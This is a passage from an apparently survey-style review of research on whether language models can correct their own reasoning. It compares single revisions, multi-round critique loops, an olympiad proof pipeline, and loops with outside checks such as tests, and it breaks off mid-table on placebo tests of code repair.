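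Huang and colleagues traced the large improvements reported in earlier papers to three flaws in the experiments. The most serious was the use of an oracle. Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, but a user who needs a model to solve a problem wouldn't normally have those answers. The methods' gains disappeared once the model had to decide for itself when to stop.

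Another flaw was comparing methods that generated different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds generated nine responses and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers, reached 88.2% with nine responses and 85.3% with only six, so generating more independent answers helped more than debate did. One likely reason is that voting works best when the answers contain different mistakes, and copies that have read each other's answers tend to make the same ones.

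The remaining flaw was a weak first prompt in the constrained generation task from *Self-Refine*. It did not clearly require the text to include every concept, but the feedback prompt instructed the model to look for missing ones. Self-correction raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0% to 67.0%, using seven calls to the model. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt requiring all the concepts, a single call scored 81.8%. Running the original self-correction procedure on those drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

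That result undermines one of the seven gains in *Self-Refine*, but the others don't all have the same problem. *Self-Refine* also compared a revised output with four independent ChatGPT outputs, and people preferred the revision to all four. Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning, and accepted that self-correction might improve style or safety, where a model can judge its own output more reliably.

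### Finding an error and fixing it

A revision can fail because the model didn't notice its mistake, or because it noticed but couldn't correct it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding and correcting mistakes separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each. The mistakes were usually plain. While sorting four words, for example, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were.

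The models did much worse. GPT-4 scored highest, correctly naming the first wrong step, or correctly reporting that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.7% on its own solutions. Prompts that made a model examine each step separately also led it to report errors in solutions that had none.

Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could repair errors when given their true locations. The software went back to the step containing the error, sampled a different one, and let the model continue from there. This repaired 43.9% of the wrong answers on the shuffled-objects puzzles and 23.5% on word sorting. As a control, they repeated the procedure from randomly chosen steps, which repaired about half as many (20.4% and 11.8%). Across all five tasks, going back to a random step made about 30% to 60% as many repairs as going back to the true error did, so a good part of the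 apparent correction comes from having another try.

They also simulated error-finders of varying accuracy. On most tasks, once the finder was correct about 60–70% of the time, the procedure fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled. No model they tested found errors that accurately. The puzzles are artificial, and most of the tasks had only 45 solutions with right answers, so the estimates of how often the procedure spoils right answers are rough.

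Later work suggests that finding errors is not the only difficulty. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured how often models recognised and repaired their wrong answers on harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, recognised 10% and repaired 29%, apparently because solving a problem again can fix an error that the model never noticed. The detection figures are hard to interpret because the test used only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

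In the same experiment, repair rates fell by about half for GPT-3.5 and Claude when each model received its own guess about where the error was. The paper concludes that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, a change too small to mean much.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested whether eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters could write themselves useful hints. Each model saw its wrong solution and the right answer, wrote a hint that was not supposed to give the answer away, and then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4%, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong and so could not lose any right answers. Some of that gain presumably came from the second try itself. Longer hints went with smaller gains, and many of the long ones were repetitive or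 drifted into unrelated statements. Writing a useful hint for a fresh attempt may be harder than correcting a draft that is still in view, so this is a demanding test. Still, it shows that a small model may be unable to explain its mistake even when given the right answer.

Larger and newer models are better at locating errors, particularly when they write their reasoning as separate steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model generated one step at a time, and if its answer was wrong, it had to name the first faulty step. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of these choices were early enough that restarting there would remove the original mistake, compared with 17% to 67% when the model had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. Restarting from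 a point before the mistake was 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting from after it. These figures are uncertain because Samanta and colleagues used the consensus of three Claude models as the true location of each error, and the three agreed unanimously in 68% of cases.

### Why the result depends on the task

Zhang's September 2026 study is the broadest test of a single revision, covering 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, the yes/no reading test, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, where models judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. The most extreme changes were in two coding models on Corr2Cause. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 81.7% to 40.4%.

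The difference between the BoolQ and GSM8K results probably comes partly from the starting scores, since a model that starts with a high score has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Some starting scores on GSM8K were surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 21.7% and Llama-3.1-8B even less, although the much older GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% in 2023. This suggests that Zhang's testing procedure lowered the starting scores, and a better first prompt might have produced some of the gain without any revision.

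The procedure can also hide what a model does. When OLMo-3-7B revised its answers on GSM8K, the software kept the original answer unless the model explicitly changed it. That rule preserved 1,301 of the 1,319 answers, and for about a third of those the model had not given a usable verdict. The model had 533 right answers both before and after revision, but this does not show that its judgments were stable.

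Zhang also tested the wording of the request. Eleven models revised the same BoolQ answers under five instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep an answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. When pushed to change their answers, the models corrected more errors but introduced even more new ones.

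A system can also choose which answers to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, using features such as the model's confidence in its first answer. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. In other cases the classifiers blocked useful revisions, and for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause they eliminated the entire gain from revising. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The method is also only loosely "intrinsic", since the classifiers learned from answers that someone had already graded.

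Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks according to how easily a model could check its own answer. At one extreme is SAT, a logic problem in which the model must assign true or false to a set of variables so that a list of conditions all hold. Finding an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. All five models improved:

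| Model | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% |

Stav and colleagues did not compare these results with an equal number of fresh attempts, a comparison that Huang and colleagues had recommended. The pattern of changes still suggests that the models really were checking their answers. Mistral Large solved only about a third of the problems at first, so fresh attempts would probably have lost many of its right answers. Instead, it changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected half of its wrong answers.

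The result was different on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On its multiple-choice questions, revision raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 34.2% to 35.4%, which was not a statistically significant change. The model corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, so there was little sign that it could tell which answers needed changing.

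Between these extremes, Stav and colleagues looked at the component tasks of BBEH, a varied set of reasoning problems. Two other language models rated how easy each task's answers were to check, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision (1 would be a perfect correlation). Ratings of how much reasoning a task required had a correlation of 0.54 with that gain. This fits the earlier contrast between counting missing concepts and spotting a faulty equation, although the ratings are only the opinions of language models.

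When no answer is clearly right, a model may revise its answer without a good reason. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, but the gain was statistically significant for only two.

### Models that already check their work

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and it often includes checks and changes of direction. Much of the self-critique has therefore already happened before an outside loop begins. In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran some of the same models with and without this extended thinking, which provides a useful comparison. As a baseline for their own method, they applied the *Self-Refine* loop for up to three rounds to 170 competition mathematics problems.

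| Model | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.9% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking (low effort) | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking | 37.6% | 41.2% |

The average score rose from 45.6% to 52.2% after revision, so the claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds in general. But for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, thinking before the first answer helped much more than revising afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking gave the strongest first answers, but it solved nine fewer problems after revising them. The three other prompt-only correction methods in the study also lowered its score.

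Zou and colleagues also tried taking a consensus of three sampled solutions, which scored lower than the loop. The consensus also scored below a single first answer on average, which suggests that it was a poor version of voting, so the comparison provides little evidence about voting in general. Their own method, BiVerify, checks an answer against the conditions of the problem and then checks the reasoning that led to it. It raised the average to 65.7%, but it also uses software for algebra and exact calculation, so the model is no longer its only critic.

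Samanta and colleagues also ran their eight models without any outside signal of correctness, and two of the models gained about 20 points. Each model judged its own answer and, if it found a fault, went back to the faulty step and continued from there, using its own criticism as a guide. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, behaved quite differently from the rest:

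| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers accepted | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% | 43% | −2.2 |
| Llama 70B | 42% | 91% | +0.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 15% | 95% | +0.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 43% | 95% | +0.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 85% | 89% | +19.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 92% | +22.0 |

The procedure allowed up to ten rounds, but in a close variant with almost the same gain, gpt-oss-120B averaged only 0.6 corrections per problem. Nearly all of its improvement therefore came from one or two revisions. The original loop from *Self-Refine* did nearly as well, with a gain of about 20 points, so the step-by-step format can't have been the main cause. Unlike the other models, the gpt-oss models could recognise both their right and their wrong answers. Llama 3B flagged most of its wrong answers, but it also rejected more than half of its right ones.

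This is the best evidence that a model can criticize its own reasoning well, but it is weaker evidence that criticism is a good use of computation. The first answers from gpt-oss-120B averaged about 530 tokens. In the variant just mentioned, checking and revising added about 10,900 more, nearly all of them spent on checking. Taking the most common of ten answers raised the model's accuracy by only about 5 points, so the loop did more than repeated sampling could. A tougher comparison would let the model spend the same roughly 11,000 tokens thinking before it answered. Much of the loop's gain might then disappear, given what thinking did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

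*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that even leading models gained little from self-critique on tasks without a single right answer. It tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, among them law examinations and university essay questions. GPT-4.1 marked each response against a checklist of about ten requirements. Over five turns without guidance, the commercial reasoning models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% when the prompt named the requirements that a response had missed, so these models could evidently make almost any improvement described to them.

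The comparison is a little unfair to self-critique, because the guidance consisted of the same checklist items that determined the score. Some of those items may reflect what a particular examiner wanted, which a model could not work out from the question. But specialists with doctorates judged 96% of a sample of the items appropriate, so arbitrary marking can't explain most of Lee and colleagues' result.

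Few experiments of this kind have tested frontier reasoning models. Zhang's study covers 29 models but none of the leading commercial ones, and Lee and colleagues tested models from 2025. The strongest general model in these 2026 experiments is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Stav and colleagues ran on only some of their tasks. It gained 3 points on SAT, the most it could have gained, so that result can't show how good a critic the model is. On the open-ended BBEH problems, it gained 1.4 points.

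Nearly all of these experiments also use questions with short answers, because those are easy to mark. A model that works for hours on a program or a proof produces many intermediate results that it can compare with one another. This gives it more ways to find errors than a word problem does, but also much more correct work that it could wrongly change.

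## Experiments that repeat the critique for many rounds

Most of the experiments in the previous section stopped after one or two revisions. The two-rate model predicts that a longer loop will soon level off. Several research teams have run loops of 4 to 64 rounds. The simplest loops level off within a few rounds, but more elaborate ones have improved for longer and solved problems that the same models usually fail to solve.

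### How much the text changes

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested ten rounds of self-critique on three small models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The main measure was normalised edit distance, roughly the share of a text that has to change to turn one version into the next.

In half of the 144 runs, the models worked only from their own last answer. The average change per round fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini, which was still altering about a sixth of its text each round. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. In the other half of the runs, the model received one outside check at round three, such as a single calculation, and then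 went back to criticising itself. The average change rose by 28%, from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

DeVilling concludes that self-correction has a structural limit, because a model with no outside evidence can only reword what it has. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The prompt told the models to improve their answers without adding new information, which discouraged some of the changes the study then found missing. The 28% rebound was in how much the models rewrote, not in accuracy. Also, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unaided runs met the study's own definition of a plateau, an average change below 0.05 over three rounds.

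A later study found much faster settling in a far stronger model. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, with its extended reasoning switched off. The prompt asked for clearer and more concise writing and told the model to preserve every claim and number. An exponential curve fitted the average size of the edits almost perfectly (R² = 0.99):

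Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

Δₜ is the edit distance between versions t and t + 1. Each round's edits were about 40% as large as those of the round before, apart from a floor of 0.007. When the model always chose the most probable next token, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Four of the 50 abstracts still changed slightly in the last round, but further rounds with that prompt would have changed almost nothing.

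### Small edits and quality

Edit distance can show that a loop has stopped changing its output, but not whether the changes improved it. Edits that shrink from round to round therefore do not show that quality has stopped rising. Changing one digit can correct a wrong answer, and changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" can fix a program, while a paraphrase can alter half of a text without improving it.

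Wu and colleagues also measured quality. They gave ten of the abstracts to another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored three versions of each out of 5:

| | Original | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Scientific style | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Technical fidelity | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Gemini chose the tenth version every time. Most of the improvement in conciseness and style came in rounds two through ten, although the first round made the largest edits.

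This is weak evidence of quality, since it rests on ten abstracts and one judge that gave the final versions full marks for everything. Language models may also rate similar kinds of prose highly, in which case GPT-5.5 was moving towards a style that Gemini scores well but a human editor might not. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in literary translation by nine models. Refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. It also made the translations more like the refining model's own writing.

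### The olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems that require complete proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for these problems entirely out of prompts. They ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools. It works as follows:

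1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer and asks for partial results if the model cannot find a full proof.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. A different prompt tells the same model to act as an examiner, checking every step without repairing anything. The model lists "critical errors", which break the argument, and "justification gaps", where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
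4. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and deletes any mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the proof in response to the list, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. Before accepting a proof, the software runs the examiner five times, and the proof has to pass every time. If serious faults persist through the rounds, the software rejects the proof and can start again from step 1.

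The five-pass rule makes it hard for a flawed proof to pass by luck. If one reading misses a fatal error 30% of the time and the readings are independent, all five will miss it only 0.24% of the time. But the rule can also reject sound proofs. If each reading wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time, only 59% of sound proofs will pass all five. In practice, readings by the same model aren't independent, so an error that the model tends to overlook could pass every check.

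The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. For comparison, MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

### What could explain the olympiad result

Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Huang and Yang added step 2 partly to give the model another 32,768 tokens. A model that could reason for longer in one call might have made some of the same progress without criticism.

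The comparison doesn't equalise computation, either. The baseline selected one answer from 32 attempts, while the pipeline could check and revise repeatedly and then start over. Huang and Yang's first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 with Gemini relied on hints to use induction and analytic geometry. The pipeline later solved both without hints but needed more computation, which suggests that its success came partly from searching more.

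They also didn't measure the examiner's error rates, and report only from experience that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to trivial gaps. Six problems is also a very small sample, and five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%. Using three models doesn't enlarge the sample of problems, and all three failed on Problem 6.

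MathArena also ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a second competition, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%. Huang and Yang could not have tuned their prompts to these problems, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke of one olympiad. The pipeline still used far more computation than the model alone.

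A similar loop with a newer model gives an idea of that cost. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro on the same six olympiad problems and marked the proofs by hand. They compared an examiner that read the whole proof 12 times, and rejected it if any reading found an error, with a "progressive" one. The progressive examiner read the whole proof first, then each half, then smaller and smaller pieces, and stopped as soon as it found a mistake.

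| | No loop | 12 whole-proof readings | Progressive readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Problem 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Problem 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Problem 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (out of 42) | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Tokens, weighted by price | 129,000 | 1,310,000 | 985,000 |

The loop scored 4 to 9 points higher but used about eight to ten times as many tokens. Only one proof received full marks, whereas the original pipeline solved five problems, even though Gemini 3 Pro is the newer model. The two experiments used different prompts, graders and rules for restarting, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it shows how much the result can depend on those choices.

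It also shows that a better examiner can help more than additional readings. The progressive examiner gained five points over the other one while using a quarter fewer tokens. In a separate test on 1,000 human-graded proofs, GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of flawed proofs in a single reading and 82% with progressive readings, but the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. A majority vote among several readings barely helped, because a flawed proof still passes when most readings miss the error. Rejecting a proof after a single objection avoids that problem, as does Huang and Yang's rule of five clean passes. DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained to check proofs, runs 64 checks on every candidate.

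### A loop that keeps notes

*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a written record of the model's failures to the loop. In each round, the model writes one or more solutions, each using a different strategy, and chooses the best. It then compares the others with the chosen one and adds short warnings to a list, which it reads before the next round. The list covers a single problem and never took up more than 1.5% of the text the model can process at once.

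On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B each ran for 64 rounds, with a running vote over the answers so far. The vote improved over the rounds and reached 100% for both models. A vote over 64 independent attempts scored 96.7% for gpt-oss-120b, one problem fewer than the loop, and 93.3% for Qwen3-235B, two fewer. Each model missed one problem in one of its three complete runs, and in that run gpt-oss-120b only matched the independent vote. Zhuang and colleagues call the mathematics results preliminary.

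Their main experiment used 203 hard programming problems, with eight rounds of two programs each. These runs were not purely self-critique, because the model wrote its own tests and software ran the programs on them. A version without that step shows how much the model achieved by reasoning alone:

| Problems solved | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Loop without running tests | 66.5% | 61.6% |
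| Loop running its own tests | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| Loop without running tests, if an oracle picked the best round | 78.3% | 77.8% |

The loop raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by 3.0 points and that of o3 by 4.5, without running any of the programs. Its main weakness was choosing between programs. o4-mini wrote a correct program in at least one round for 78.3% of the problems, but its final choice was correct for only 66.5%.

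The loop could also replace correct solutions with wrong ones. Even with tests, o4-mini ended up failing 15% of all the problems after solving them at the first attempt, or about a quarter of those it had first solved. It still improved overall, because it solved another 28% of the problems after failing them at first.

One problem, turning one string of binary digits into another at the lowest cost, shows how the notes can help. For four rounds the model tried approaches that included switching off every unwanted 1 before switching on any new ones. It wrote in its notes that this order was the trouble, and that temporarily switching off some correct digits could lower the cost. In round five it found an algorithm that did this, and it kept the correct solution for the remaining rounds.

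Zhuang and colleagues count 36 "breakthroughs", problems that the model failed in ten independent attempts but the loop eventually solved. The loop produced 16 programs for each problem, so some of these could be luck. A model with a 5% chance per attempt fails ten times in a row 60% of the time, and succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time. In a fairer comparison, where both methods produced the same number of programs, the loop found a correct program for 2 to 7 percentage points more of the problems than independent sampling did. This is modest but real evidence that the loop can solve more problems, although the comparison doesn't count the model calls used to write notes.

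### Refining several answers at once

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combined self-critique with voting. The model starts from eight independent solutions. In each of four rounds, it continues or rewrites every solution, then criticises and corrects it, with no tools or outside verifier. A vote over the eight final answers decides the result.

This method beat an ordinary vote over eight answers on most of the tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with the method, up from 29.4% with the ordinary vote. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved less, from 79.0% to 81.6%.

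But the comparison holds only the number of starting solutions equal. An ordinary eight-way vote takes eight calls to the model, whereas four rounds of refinement take 104, because each round adds three calls per solution. The paper's computation totals imply that refinement used between 6 and 34 times as much computation as the vote, depending on the model, if eight samples take eight times as much as one. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give voting the same total budget.

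The critique also seems to have contributed little. Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6% on MATH500 when it kept rewriting its solutions without critiquing them, so the critique added only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained. The model's single-attempt score was 26.2%, so much of the improvement may have come from completing or tidying up poor first answers.

Accuracy did not rise steadily with more rounds. These are the scores on AMC problems, from an easier American competition, with eight solutions refined in parallel:

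| Rounds | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 40.0% |

Each problem is worth 2.5 points here, so most of these ups and downs could be chance, but there is no sign of continuing improvement. For some models and rounds, correction made the individual solutions worse overall, although this was not visible in the scores after voting.

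The paper's worked example also illustrates how unreliable the critiques were. The paper presents it as a success for self-critique, but the original solution to the geometry problem already had the right answer, 28°. The critique referred to a right angle that the problem does not mention and proposed an equation that would have given an answer of −34°. The corrected solution did not use that equation and reached 28° by another route.

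### What extra rounds cost

Repeated sampling is an obvious alternative use of the same computation, and it also has diminishing returns. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared it with self-critique on Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 67.9% to 74.4%, but used 16 times as many tokens as a single answer. In all 18 comparisons that had a model inspect its own output, it scored below voting with the same number of tokens. For the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind.

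These are small models, and the result may not carry over to better critics. In Samanta and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b gained far more from self-critique than from a vote. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* also reports that repeatedly improving a single answer gave better accuracy than one long chain of thought, which may answer part of the objection to the olympiad result.

Chen and colleagues cite the broadest comparison, an analysis of 34 ways of using extra computation, including voting, self-refinement, debate and systems that combine several models' answers. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 percentage points, and it took about 20 times the computation. Because this is the best result from all 34 methods, it is not an estimate of what self-critique adds. Voting levelled off early, while methods using several agents kept improving.

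Even a single loop can use many more tokens for a small gain. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), Self-Refine changed accuracy by −2 to +2 points in four settings, all well within the margin of error. In one of the settings where it gained 2 points, it doubled the tokens used per correct answer.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, counted the dollar cost of every model call. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7% of 60 difficult mathematics problems at 5.1 cents per problem. One round of critique and revision raised this to 80.0%, or two more problems, at 9.6 cents. Having the model write three solutions and choose one of them reached 86.7%, at 17.6 cents.

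They also had the model review its work after every two steps on tasks that involve operating apps. Flash's success rate fell from 48.7% to 34.4%, and the cost rose by half. Actions in these tasks change the app's state, so a mistaken change of plan is harder to undo than a mistaken edit to a draft.

### What moves the plateau

As with single revisions, the results of repeated critique depend largely on how easily the model can detect its errors. GPT-5.5's style scores kept rising with later edits, but o4-mini often chose the wrong program until it could run tests.

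Using different prompts for writing and checking may also help, as in the olympiad pipeline, where the examiner's prompt forbids any attempt to repair the solution. The evidence is indirect, because Huang and Yang changed many things at once. The comparison between the two examiners for Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence that how a model checks its work affects the loop's final result.

Variety helps when a model would otherwise repeat the same mistake. In the note-keeping loop, new strategies and warnings led to correct programs that independent sampling missed. But starting several programs per round added little in the long run. o4-mini's loops ended with a correct program for about 78% to 82% of the problems, whether they used two, four or eight programs per round.

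Accuracy can also plateau because a model's limited context window has to hold its earlier drafts and criticisms as well as the new answer. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that, with the smallest window tested, going from one round of refinement to three lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 44.3 points. Larger windows recovered the loss. In a related result, Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 93% when they gave a model its full earlier answers instead of short notes.

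Better weights can raise the plateau, but more rounds do not. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the same size trained for reasoning. The ordinary model could not catch up even with 256 samples per question. In *SRPO* (2026), a model trained to use its own reflections gained an average of 1.8 points per extra round of refinement, compared with 0.9 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning.

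The size of the gain also depends on how skilled the model already is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that extra computation helps most at middling levels of skill, when the model can find correct solutions but not reliably.

Someone who only wants the right answer may do better paying for a stronger model than for self-critique. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.0% of the problems in one attempt, at 10.3 cents per problem. It cost less than one cent more per problem than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a round of self-critique, and its accuracy was 15 percentage points higher.

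## Experiments that add an outside check

An outside check, such as a test suite or a search engine, can help a self-critique loop by supplying a verdict, which the system can use to decide which answer to keep and when to stop revising. It may also supply details of what went wrong, such as the line where a program crashed, which the model can use in its next attempt.

A reliable outside check is useful even if the model never revises its answers, because it can be used to identify a single correct attempt among many independent ones. When the model revises repeatedly, the check also keeps it from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

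An explanation can also contain information that the model lacks. Liu and colleagues give the example of CRITIC, in which a model checks its answers with a search engine and by running code. A search may turn up a fact that was not in the model's training data. Running a program shows its output on a particular input. The model could have worked out that output itself but may have got it wrong.

### Which verifiers are most reliable

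| Verifier | What acceptance shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement may not express what its author meant |
| Tests or a program run | The program works on the inputs tried | It may fail on other inputs |
| Search results | A document supports the claim | The document may be wrong or beside the point |
| Trained judge | The answer resembles those that scored well in training | Some bad answers also score well |
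| The model's own confidence | The model finds the answer plausible | The judgement shares the model's blind spots |

Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest and a model's assessment of itself lowest. From their survey of the literature, they observe that the strongest results in self-improvement tend to come with the strongest verifiers. Nobody has measured this pattern on a common scale, and the tasks differ in other ways too. For example, proof checkers work only on precisely stated problems, where progress is also easier to recognise. The middle of the ranking is also debatable, since a good trained judge may catch errors that a limited test suite misses.

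In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) compared informal arguments with checked ones on the same task. They gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs and asked them to show that the two programs in each pair always behave identically. In one pair, both programs compute part of a fractal image and reset two variables for every pixel, but at different points in the loop. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but it argued that the variables matched at a point where they were (0, 0) in one program and (5, 0) in the other. When it had to write the argument in a format that software could check, it found a correct version.

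Without feedback, the checker accepted 56.4% of the models' proofs. When the models could see which steps had failed and revise them, the acceptance rate rose to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. Some of that rise may be due to the extra attempts alone. The models were fairly good judges of single steps, wrongly accepting only 6.6% of the claims the software had refuted, but one false step invalidates a proof.

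### Reflexion and its missing comparison

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, was one of the first methods to combine self-critique with outside feedback. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the software includes it in the prompt for the next attempt. On programming problems, the model wrote its own tests and the software ran them.

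With GPT-4, Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, compared with 80% for a single attempt. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, it solved 77%, compared with 80% for a single attempt. The quality of the tests the model wrote to check its programs probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Among programs that passed those tests, about 1% were wrong on HumanEval and about 16% on MBPP.

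In this comparison, as in some of the early self-critique experiments, the loop's measured gain includes any benefit from its extra attempts. Feedback may also reveal only a formatting mistake. Several studies in 2026 tried to separate these effects.

### Placebo tests of code repair

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) compared test feedback with a placebo, using three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and fixed weights. The study took 290 cases in which a model had failed a programming task eight times, and gave the model four more attempts under each of several conditions. In one condition, the prompt contained the failed program and up to six facts about the tests it had failed, such as an input and the expected output. The placebo prompt contained the same kind of failed program, but replaced the facts with an equal number of generic remarks about good code.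 A task counted as solved only if a new program also passed hidden tests.

| What the model saw besides the task | Tasks solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected solution | 23 |
| Facts about failed tests | 15 |
| The failed program | 8 |
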